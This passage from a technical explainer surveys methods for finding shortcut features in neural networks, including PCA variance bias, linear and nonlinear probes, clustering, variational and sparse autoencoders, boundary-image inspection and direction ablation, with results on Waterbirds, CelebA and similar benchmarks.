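In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a string of random bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining bits are noise. Each feature has its own output, and the features are statistically independent. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

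In a planted dataset, the network can use either the core feature or the cue to predict the label. Here it needs both features equally, so a difference in how strongly it encodes them can't come from one being more useful.

To measure that strength, the researchers predicted the activation of every unit from the value of one feature, using linear regression. The *variance explained* by the feature is

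R² = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance of the activations).

The regression was fitted on one set of inputs, and R² was calculated on another. If a feature has two equally common values, the regression predicts the mean activation for each value. The feature then explains a variance of D²/4, where D is the distance between the two means.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the hard one only around 5%. The mean activations for a feature's two values were therefore about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. This need not affect the network's answers, because the output layer can weight the hard feature's direction three times as heavily.

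### What the leading components show

Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components and saw two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster contained a mix of both values of the hard feature. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network computed one simple feature.

The researchers then kept only the first few components. In one network, two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept four. Discarding the leading components damaged the easy feature first.

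Adding more easy features pushed the hard one further down the ranking of components. It appeared in the third component with one easy feature, in the fourth with two, and in the fifth or sixth with three or four. t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map that keeps neighbouring points together, showed the hard feature more clearly than the leading components did, but with four easy features it would have been difficult to notice without labels. A network trained on photographs may compute hundreds of features, so a hard one could rank very low.

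An intervention confirmed that the network used both directions. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted for its two values, then shifted the activations of the test inputs by positive or negative multiples of this difference. A large enough shift along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input, without changing any answer for the hard feature. Shifting along the hard feature's direction flipped only the answers for the hard feature, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift, because the mean activations for its two values were closer together.

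A researcher can check an image classifier in the same way, by keeping the leading components, replacing the others with their average values, and passing the result to the output layer. If accuracy falls in any group, the network uses something in the discarded components, so the search is incomplete. The test doesn't identify the missing feature.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

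Easy features explain more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned it almost immediately in training. The variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When they trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

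Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Suppose the feature is whether two bits, X and Y, differ. One unit could be active when X is 1 and Y is 0, and another when Y is 1 and X is 0. Adding the two units gives the feature. Each unit is active for a quarter of the inputs, so its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. It is active half of the time when the bits differ and never when they match, so the feature explains a variance of (½)²/4 = 1/16. This is only a third of the unit's variance, even though the unit is used only to compute the feature. An easy bit explains all the variance of a unit that copies it.

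Lampinen and colleagues tested this by predicting activations from all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits instead of from their sum. This alone left a large gap. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight lead. Together, the two causes explain the bias in these networks. But the correction is of little use in searching for an unknown feature, because it requires knowing which inputs the feature depends on.

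In another experiment, the networks perfectly computed two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%, and the rare features explained less variance. This is partly arithmetic, because a feature present in a share p of the inputs explains a variance of p(1 − p)D², which is 0.25D² at 50% and 0.09D² at 10%. A marking on a tenth of a hospital's X-rays would therefore explain about a third as much variance as one on half of them, even if the network separated the images equally well in both cases.

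### Exceptions to the bias

A network doesn't always encode the easiest feature most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues made pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three properties. Ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour, the easiest property to learn, most strongly. ResNets, which have residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, encoded shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first and shape last.

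The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour properties spread over a large area, but adding them to the networks for bit strings didn't reverse the bias. The ResNet result also depended on the pictures. When the researchers added two more objects that the network had to ignore and reduced each property to two classes, colour and texture were stronger than shape. ResNets are the usual choice for Waterbirds, so the first component of a Waterbirds network may not represent the easiest feature.

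Dropout, which switches off random units during training, caused another exception. At moderate dropout rates, the networks for bit strings encoded the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one if they were trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, but only once training had fully converged. With plain gradient descent, they still encoded the easy feature more strongly. Transformers trained on sequences of letters kept roughly the same biases with dropout.

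### Variance does not measure importance

Some tools still measure importance by variance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for auditing shortcuts, defines the importance of a concept as its share of the variance explained in a layer. By that definition, the easy bit would be about ten times as important as the hard feature, although the network needs both.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes an extreme case in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. After the third block of layers, two of the 768 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance, but keeping only the high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. The paper proposes multiplying a direction's variance by its sensitivity, which is how much the output changes after a move of fixed size along it. This correction is sensible, but it doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, because the paper also reports that sensitivity was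 about equal in all directions. Multiplying by it would therefore leave importance as concentrated as variance.

Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help much, because most directions contain only noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its penultimate layer. They also warn that interventions don't fully solve the problem, since researchers usually use PCA or a similar method to choose which directions to test. An intervention can confirm that a direction matters without showing that it is the only one that does, and a strong intervention on one feature may hide the contribution of another.

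PCA's bias toward high-variance directions often helps when searching for shortcuts. Shortcuts tend to be common and easy to extract, and the simplicity bias that makes a network rely on them also tends to give them large components. PCA is therefore a reasonable first method for finding a digit's colour or a bird's background. It is much less suitable for finding a rare marking or a cue that depends on a combination of properties, and a failed search is weak evidence that no such feature exists. Sparse autoencoders, which the next section covers, may share this bias because their training also favours reproducing high-variance directions.

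PCA can miss the core feature. If the leading components of a Waterbirds network showed only land and water, the network might still encode the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks trained on Waterbirds and found that the earlier layers had encoded the birds well.

This retraining needs balanced data. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's frozen activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally often. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, they relied increasingly on the easy one. A new output layer trained on skewed data could therefore bring the shortcut back.

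### Components that encode position

A leading component can also represent something unrelated to the content of the images. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) examined six vision transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. In all six, some of the leading components mainly separated image patches on the left from those on the right, or patches at the top from those at the bottom. Two transformers trained in other ways, DINO and DeiT3, did not show this pattern.

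Someone analysing bird photographs could easily mistake a top–bottom component for a feature that separates sky from water. To distinguish the two, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues ran the networks on 50,000 synthetic images of random noise and smooth gradients. A component that responds to position should behave the same on these images as on photographs, while one that responds to sky should behave differently.

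Their score makes this comparison at every patch position. If P is the share of real images in which the component is positive at that position, and Q is the same share for the synthetic images, the score is

2(PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q)) / (√(P² + (1 − P)²) + √(Q² + (1 − Q)²)),

averaged over all positions. It is 1 when the component always has the same sign at a given position in both kinds of image, and 0 when the signs are always opposite. Each of the six networks had at least two components above 0.75, and the other two networks had none. A component that is positive half of the time everywhere already scores 0.71, so a value just above 0.75 would prove little by itself. The stronger evidence is that maps of P and Q show the same left–right and top–bottom patterns.

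Testing with a trained probe can fail to reveal the problem. A linear classifier on the DINOv2 network scored 81.13% with the original activations and 81.15% after the researchers suppressed the position components. A classifier can learn from labels to ignore position, but PCA uses no labels and so cannot identify position as irrelevant.

It is less clear how much these components harm methods that don't use labels. For a network called CAPI, suppressing the position components raised the overlap between the objects found by an unsupervised method and the true objects from 66.1% to 68.0%. Using another principal component to decide which part of the picture was the object raised it further, to 78.1%.

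If position has an additive effect on activations, subtracting the average activation at each patch position before running PCA should remove that effect. Averaging all the patches of an image into one vector does something similar, because every image contains the same positions.

Language models can have an even larger component of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component explained about 93% of the variance in several middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, compared with about 4% to 5% in untrained copies. The likely cause is massive activations, extremely large values that language models produce in a few units for a few words. After the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, the first component explained 6%.

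A control network trained with a random cue should rule this component out as a planted cue, because that network would probably contain the same component. An untrained control would not rule it out, because the component grew enormously during training.

### A feature stored as a distance

PCA and linear probes both look for directions, but some features don't have one. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, challenged people to find such a feature. The network reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or is a question. In one 64-unit layer, all but one of the features have a direction.

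Comparing linear probes with the network's own answers shows which feature is represented differently from the others. Probes for seven features scored between about 97% and 100%, but the probe for "country", which is whether the text mentions a country, scored about 44.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The network itself was right about this feature about 96.4% of the time. Its later layers receive only this layer's activations, so those activations must contain the information in a form the linear probe could not read.

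The network stores "country" as distance from the centre of a plane within the 64-dimensional space. Texts that mention a country lie near the centre, and the others lie further out on all sides. The angle around the centre predicts "food" and "sentiment" with about 98% accuracy but "country" with only 46%.

An idealised ring shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose half of the texts lie at the centre, (0, 0), and the other half are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2. Along any direction in the plane, the centre texts score 0 and the ring texts score from −2 to 2, half on each side of zero. Any straight line with the centre on one side therefore has at least half of the ring on that side too, so no linear classifier can be more than 75% accurate.

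Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, doesn't reach even 75%. When its weights are zero, the slope of its loss depends on the difference between the two class means. Both means are at the centre, so the slope is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it, and the probe gives every text a probability of 50%.

The squared distance, x² + y², is 0 at the centre and 4 on the ring, so a threshold of 2 classifies every text correctly. A linear classifier can apply this rule if it receives x² and y² as inputs.

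In this example, the variance is 1 along every direction in the plane, so the principal components are not unique. On any component, the two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread. A researcher who compared means or calculated the AUC would miss the feature, but would find it by comparing the spreads or by squaring the centred scores first.

In the real network, the other seven features also contributed variance, so a plot of the leading components showed no clean boundary, although texts that mention a country tended to lie closer to the middle. A quadratic probe, which also uses the squares and products of its inputs, reached an AUC of 0.97 on the first eight components, compared with 0.49 for a linear probe on the layer. Squaring the scores along one well-chosen direction worked about as well as the quadratic probe, because a disc projected onto a line becomes a segment in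 the middle of it.

Probing the neighbouring layers is another simple check. A linear probe detected "country" with about 99% accuracy in the layer before and 96% in the layer after. The missing direction was also present in the same layer before its ReLU. Most of the linear signal was in units that were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU erased it by setting negative values to zero, leaving only the distance.

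The network uses this distance for its "country" answer. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed that answer in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases.

### When to look for a nonlinear feature

BlueDot chose this network for its unusual encoding, so the puzzle doesn't show how often such features arise. Similar shapes do occur elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that represent a word's position in a sequence by concentric shapes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested whether two models trained on addition arrange last digits in a ring. A probe that places numbers around a circle identified the last digit with 84% accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit sums, but only 11%, about chance, in one trained on three-digit sums. If the ten digits are evenly spaced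 in order around a ring, a straight line can cut off any single digit but can't separate the even digits from the odd ones.

A very flexible probe is a poor default because it needs more data and may itself compute the feature, a risk that *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also warns about. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on language-model activations in 72 settings, with 300 examples in each. Small neural networks improved the AUC by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and another kind of nonlinear probe never improved it by that much. The paper recommends trying a nonlinear probe only where a linear one does measurably worse than expected.

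In the puzzle, the network's output for "country" revealed the shortfall. An image classifier has no output for a planted cue, but its flip rate can serve the same purpose. If recolouring a digit often changes the prediction, but a linear probe can't recover colour from a layer that all the information passes through, that layer probably encodes colour nonlinearly.

The penultimate layer is a safer place to look for a shortcut, because a cue that raises the average class score, w·h + b, must also shift the average activation along w. A shortcut that consistently favours one class therefore leaves a linear trace there, even if an earlier layer stores it as a distance. The trace may still be too small to appear among the leading components.

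## Clustering, autoencoders and example inspection

Methods that make different assumptions may find a cue that PCA misses. Researchers have clustered activations, trained autoencoders to describe images or activations with a few features, and inspected the images on which a network is least certain. Most of these methods can start without labels for the cue.

### Clustering each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced a method called GEORGE.

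1. Train a network in the standard way and record its penultimate-layer activations.
2. Compress the activations with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, keeps neighbouring points together.
3. Split each class into clusters, choosing the number automatically by how well separated they are.
4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with true group labels.

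Sohoni and colleagues give a good reason to expect a shortcut to leave some trace in the network's activations. The prediction depends only on the activations, so if two groups in a class had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means the groups are at least partly separable, though groups can also be separable without a gap.

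The clusters on Waterbirds were impure. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these could make up as little as 19% of its images. Even 19% is nearly four times the group's share of the class, which is enough to help Group DRO. But someone looking at ten random images from such a cluster might see only two land backgrounds and could easily miss the pattern.

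### What the clusters follow

The size of the groups explains part of the difficulty. The standard algorithm, k-means, minimises the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Splitting off a group lowers this average by the variance that the group's distance from the rest adds to the class. For the exceptions in the two-feature model from the section on PCA, which lie at a distance of 4, the reduction is 0.76. A difference that divides the class in half, such as seabirds versus waterfowl, gives the same reduction at a distance of only 1.74. Clustering, like PCA, therefore tends to pick out features with a lot of variance.

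Sohoni and colleagues noticed that k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. Their algorithm therefore splits the clusters further and keeps the new ones that are distinct enough.

Clustering works much better when the cue divides a class evenly, as the coloured patch does among benign skin lesions. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered these images, the patch-free clusters combined identified the patch-free images with over 99% precision and 97% recall. In 70% of runs, the patch-free images also split by whether doctors had needed a biopsy. On handwritten digits, 60% of runs divided the sevens into two writing styles. Clusters can reflect a shortcut, the difficulty of a case or a harmless variation, and someone has to look at the images to tell which.

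Clustering results also depend on which network supplies the activations. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered CelebA with features from a large pretrained network, worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On their other datasets, the trained classifier's own activations worked better. Clusters from another network can reveal a pattern in the data, but they are not evidence that the classifier encodes it.

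Luo and colleagues, whose 2026 method generates images for rare clusters, also use a separate network, CLIP. They report a purity of 93.7% on Waterbirds, which is the share of images with the most common background in their cluster. However, one cluster per class would already give 86%, and another pretrained network, DINOv2, reached only 86.9%. Their result on CelebA is much stronger, at 98.2% compared with 58% for one cluster per class.

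### Clustering by texture and colour

Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, chose a description of the image that suits backgrounds. A convolutional layer produces a table φ with one row for each of M positions and one column for each visual pattern it detects. Its Gram matrix is

G = (1/M) φᵀφ.

Each entry measures how strongly two patterns occur together, averaged over all positions. The matrix therefore describes textures and colours but not where they are, which is why programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting use it.

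The researchers trained a network briefly, so it would mainly learn easy features, and ran k-means on the Gram matrices of all the images together. They combined the clusters with the class labels to form groups for Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.3%, compared with 65.0% for standard training. The clusters matched the true backgrounds of 93.4% of the validation images. This is much better evidence than Luo and colleagues' similar figure, because the validation images are split evenly between the two backgrounds, so guessing would score only 50%.

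Many of the mismatches were ambiguous, such as land scenes with a lot of water. Roburin and colleagues suggest that this is why Group DRO did slightly better with their clusters than with the true labels, where it reached 83.9%.

The method barely improved accuracy on a dataset in which ten kinds of object appeared on several backgrounds. Accuracy on randomly chosen backgrounds was 72.4%, compared with 71.9% for standard training and 79.0% for Group DRO with true labels. A Gram matrix is also likely to miss a small cue, such as the grey square in Decoy MNIST, because it averages over all positions and the cue would contribute little to that average.

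### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses an image into a few numbers, called factors, and represents each one as a bell curve instead of an exact value. A common version, the beta-VAE, minimises

reconstruction error + β × (deviation of the factors from independent standard bell curves).

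A larger β pushes the factors to vary independently, in the hope that each will describe one visible property, such as colour or size.

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, used a variational autoencoder to search datasets for shortcuts. They ranked the factors it learned by how far apart the classes were on each one, and separately by the weights a linear classifier gave them when predicting the label. They then changed each of the top factors on its own and reconstructed the image, so that a person could see what the factor controlled and judge whether it was relevant to the task.

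| Dataset | Cue | Rank by class separation | Rank by classifier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 1st of 32 | 1st of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2nd of 32 | 3rd of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3rd of 32 | 3rd of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1st of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

A person would have needed to look at only three factors per dataset. In the lemon dataset, close-ups tended to show bad lemons and more distant photographs tended to show good ones. This result is especially useful because the researchers knew of no earlier report of that shortcut. On CelebA, heatmaps from an ordinary classifier highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, which did not make the role of gender obvious.

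The VAE analyses the images and labels, not the classifier under investigation, so it can't show whether the network uses a cue.

A planted correlation also violates the assumption that the factors are independent. In a set of chest X-rays, Müller and colleagues found that one factor changed both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs. A person could still recognise the position, but a subtler cue might be hard to separate from the disease. The results also depend on the number of factors and on β, which the researchers tuned for each dataset. Small marks are another likely weakness, because omitting a few pixels barely increases the reconstruction error.

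### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works on a network's activations instead of its images. It usually has more hidden units than the layer it describes, but only a few are active for any input. If z₁, z₂, … are the hidden units' activations, the reconstruction of h is

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where each d is a learned direction and c is a constant. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² + λ (1/n) Σ Σ |zᵢⱼ|.

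The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, shrinks the activations and sets many of them to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Unlike principal components, these directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units and encodes three equally common features in directions 120° apart, with one feature in each image. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot recover the features. An SAE with three directions can reconstruct the layer's activations for each image using one active unit, and the penalty is lowest when those directions match the features.

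The penalty doesn't always separate a cue from the label, though. In the two-feature model without noise, the core feature has size 1 and the cue has size 2. The penalty per image is 1 + 2 = 3 if the SAE uses a separate direction for each feature, but only √5, or about 2.24, if it uses one direction for each group. An SAE with enough units may therefore learn "waterbird on land" and "landbird on land" instead of "land". A person might recognise the cue in either unit, but removing only one of them would not remove the background.

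### Shortcut units

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues in April 2026, tested how well an SAE isolates a known cue. They trained an SAE on penultimate-layer activations and measured how strongly each of its hidden units correlated with the cue's presence in a small labelled set. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest correlations and passed the reconstructed activations to the original output layer.

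With 25 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy for a ResNet50 on Waterbirds rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. Retraining the last layer on the same number of labels gave 78.4%. The difference was much larger on skin lesions, at 74.9% compared with 20.6%. Using labelled images from only one class worked almost as well.

The results for AlexNet, an older image network, were less favourable. On Waterbirds, the SAE raised its worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, compared with 58.4% after retraining the last layer. The cue may have been less separable in AlexNet's activations.

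The ResNet50's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed about the same until the researchers had switched off more than 70% of its hidden units. This makes the method easy to tune but also suggests that most units had little effect on the classification.

Searching for an unknown cue requires interpreting units without cue labels. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) did this for Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects named in a text, by examining the 64 inputs that activated each unit most. One unit responded to hands and was often active when the network predicted a knife or a phone, even if the object was absent or unclear. The researchers did not test whether switching the unit off changed these predictions, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the network uses hands as a shortcut for predicting these objects. SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning, covered in the next section,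 remove suspected features of this kind.

### How massive activations distort the results

The massive activations described in the previous section can make an SAE's reconstruction score misleading. If the first principal component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme example from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, which could include a cue.

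The problem also affects some vision models. In DINOv2, the first component accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the activations for image patches. The SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but they failed to explain 34.3% of the variance outside that component.

Massive activations also distort rankings of which units matter. Researchers often rank units by how much the model's loss rises when they switch each one off. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked units had no close match when the SAE was retrained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random.

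These SAEs limited the number of active units but did not penalise the size of their activations. They could therefore reconstruct the first component from many sets of directions that pointed partly along it, with the other parts cancelling out. Switching off one unit upset the cancellation and damaged the model, so the unit seemed important even though it represented nothing in particular. The L1 penalty discourages such combinations because they require larger activations. With the penalty, 95% to 100% of the top units recurred in every model tested.

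Another remedy is to remove the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected language models, this raised the share of recurring top units from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. On a planted dataset, a researcher should first check what the component represents. In the two-feature model it is almost entirely the cue, so removing it would hide the feature the researcher was looking for.

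### Images near the decision boundary

People usually interpret a unit or component by looking at the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, show how this can fail. They trained a network to classify white shapes as squares, ovals or hearts. About 60% of the training images had a square on the left, an oval in the middle or a heart on the right, compared with a third if position had been random.

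They then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, with no apparent concentration on the left. Of six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The images with scores near zero suggested that the network associated the left side with squares. Six images are very few, but the researchers saw the same pattern with a stronger planted correlation.

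The two-weight model from the section on simplicity bias helps explain this. After 100 training steps, the core feature contributes 1.1 to the score and the cue contributes 2.2. The score's magnitude is 3.3 when the two agree and 1.1 when they conflict, so the counterexamples are the images with scores nearest zero.

O'Mahony and colleagues used this idea to repair networks. For each class in CelebA, they took the 2,000 training images with scores closest to zero. After removing duplicates, these made up 2.4% of the training set but contained 55% of the network's errors. They then used a second model to remove images with doubtful labels and k-means to divide the rest into three clusters. One cluster showed blond people with short hair or other features the researchers considered masculine, which pointed to the gender shortcut that clustering the whole dataset had not revealed.

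They then retrained the last layer on images chosen from the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. The method used no group labels, but a person had to interpret the clusters. The other two CelebA clusters showed unusual photographs and hair between blond and brown, so a score near zero often has a cause other than a spurious correlation.

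### ShortcutProbe

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for what images of different classes have in common when the network gives them the same prediction. If a waterbird and a landbird are both pictured on water and the network classifies both as waterbirds, the water is a likely reason.

The method learns K directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each activation vector onto the space they span:

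s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀh.

It trains A so that the output layer still gives the shared prediction from s alone, while keeping s close to h. It then retrains the output layer to classify the original activations correctly but the projections badly.

A shared prediction does not guarantee that the projection isolates a shortcut. With two classes, projecting onto the difference between their output weights preserves the difference in scores for every image. This direction contains everything the output layer uses to choose between the classes, including the core feature.

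ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. Much of this gain came from retraining on new data. Retraining the last layer on the same half of the validation set, with only class labels, reached 90.3% on Waterbirds, where the validation backgrounds are balanced. The same retraining reached 72.2% on CelebA, so ShortcutProbe added more there. Using training images instead of new ones barely helped on Waterbirds, because the network already classified most of them correctly.

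Zheng and colleagues also found that random directions gave some improvement on a set of chest X-rays, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the method has found the right feature. The method also doesn't label the directions it learns.

The table compares the methods as tools for finding an unknown cue.

| Method | Labels needed | Human judgement needed | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
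| Clustering each class | Class | To interpret the clusters, but not to retrain with them | Cues that divide a class fairly evenly | Rare exceptions and cues weaker than other variation in the class |
| Gram-matrix clustering | Class | To interpret the clusters, but not to retrain with them | Textures and colours that fill much of the image | Small marks and mixtures of several backgrounds |
| Variational autoencoder | Class | To judge the top few factors | Large visible differences between classes | Small details and cues entangled with the core feature |
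| Sparse autoencoder | None for training; cue labels can replace inspection | To interpret units if there are no cue labels | Cues with their own direction in the activations | Cues split across units or lost in reconstruction |
| Images near the decision boundary | Class | To look for a pattern in the images | Cues that sometimes conflict with the core feature | Cues that match the label in every image |
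| ShortcutProbe | Class, on new images | None to retrain, but the feature stays unnamed | Cues that cause errors on new images | Cues that cause no errors in the available data |

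## Removing a suspected feature to test and correct the model

PCA, clustering or a sparse autoencoder can suggest that a direction represents a cue. *Ablation* then tests whether the network uses that direction, by removing it and measuring how the predictions change. If the network was using the direction as a shortcut, removing it may also correct the network.

### Projecting out a direction

For a direction v of length one, ablation replaces each activation vector h with

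h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The new vector h′ has no component along v, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The remaining layers then run on h′. At the penultimate layer, removing v changes the score of a class with output weights w by −(h·v)(w·v). To remove several directions, a researcher finds perpendicular directions that span the same space and subtracts the component along each.

Setting a component to zero can produce activations that the network never normally computes. Suppose red digits have a component of 6 along v and green ones a component of 2. Zero then lies outside the usual range, and the ablation pushes every score the same way. Replacing the component with its average, 4, avoids this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a related method called P-ClArC, which uses

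h′ = h − (h·v)v + (z·v)v,

where z is the mean activation of images without the cue. Images without the cue change little, and images with it become more like them. (SpuFix, described earlier, subtracts unwanted contributions from the class score instead.)

### A protocol with controls

Damaging almost any important direction lowers accuracy, so a fall in accuracy after ablation doesn't prove that the network used the cue. A careful test has six steps.

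1. Estimate v on one set of images and keep another set for testing.
2. Measure the network's accuracy in each group, and its flip rate on pairs that differ only in the cue.
3. Ablate v and measure both again.
4. Repeat step 3 with random directions and with the directions of highest variance.
5. Check that the core feature survives, by training a probe for it on the ablated activations of balanced images.
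6. Train a new probe for the cue on the same activations, to see whether any of the cue is left.

If the network relied on the cue, removing the suspected direction should raise accuracy in the groups where cue and label conflict and probably lower it somewhat where they agree. If accuracy falls in every group, the direction probably also carried the core feature. If nothing changes, the network may not use the direction, or it may have a second copy of the cue elsewhere.

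Random directions are a weak control in a large layer. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 0.05% of the variance on average, so removing it should do almost nothing. High-variance directions are a stricter control because removing them changes the activations at least as much as removing v does. However, on a dataset such as Waterbirds, the top principal component may itself encode the cue, in which case a random mixture of the leading components is a better comparison.

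### When the directions overlap

Ablation removes a cue cleanly only if the cue's direction is perpendicular to the core feature's. Suppose that v = (1, 0) is the cue direction and u = (0.6, 0.8) the core direction, and that the activation is

h = y·u + 2s·v + noise,

where the label y and the cue s are each +1 or −1. Removing v leaves (0, 0.8y) plus noise. The cue is gone, but the core feature has lost 20% of its length and 36% of its variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the best accuracy from the core feature falls from 97.7%, which it would have if the cue never varied, to 94.5%. If the overlap u·v were 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would fall to 73%.

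This loss is not entirely due to ablation. Any linear classifier that completely ignores the cue needs weights perpendicular to v, so it would have the same loss.

A badly estimated direction can do more harm, even if the true directions are perpendicular. A natural estimate of v is the mean activation of images with the cue minus the mean of those without it. In the two-feature model from the section on PCA, where the correlation is 0.9, this difference points along 0.9u + 2v because images with the cue mostly belong to one class. Removing it leaves a single direction, along which the average image is on the correct side of the class boundary by only 0.09 when label and cue agree and by 1.73 when they conflict. With the same noise, a classifier using that direction would be right on almost all the images where label and cue conflict but on only 57% of those where they agree.

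The remedy is to compare the mean activations of images with and without the cue within one class, where the difference points along v alone. Delzer and Bender also recommend this, and they prefer the difference of means to the weights of a linear probe because noise can pull those weights away from the direction in which the cue moves the activations.

Errors from PCA also affect removal. For example, removing the inaccurate landbird component described in the section on PCA would leave 76% of the cue's variance in place.

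### Neurons that serve both features

The simplest kind of ablation switches off individual neurons. This works only if some neurons respond to the cue and not to the core feature. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds with three pretrained networks. For each neuron, they compared how strongly the bird's pixels and the background's pixels affected it. They then trained a linear classifier on only the neurons that responded most to the bird.

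Keeping only 100 of a ResNet50's 2,048 neurons raised its worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Selecting neurons also helped a RegNetY network but made DINOv2 worse, probably because each of DINOv2's neurons responds to a mixture of bird and background. Randomly rotating the ResNet50's activation space before selecting neurons removed the advantage, so its original neurons were partly aligned with the two features.

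Choosing better directions separated the features further. Darbinyan and colleagues used balanced groups to train a linear autoencoder that divides the activations into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A classifier using only the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% with only that part's first 20 principal components. Linear classifiers trained on balanced data averaged 82.9%, so the features in the ResNet50 were mostly mixed across neurons, but a linear map could separate them.

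The autoencoder needed background labels. PCA on the original activations was no substitute. A classifier trained on the first 20 components had a worst-group accuracy of only 51.3%, and those components usually contained the background.

### SHIFT

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses them in SHIFT, a method that lets a person remove unwanted features from a classifier without any examples in which the cue and the label conflict.

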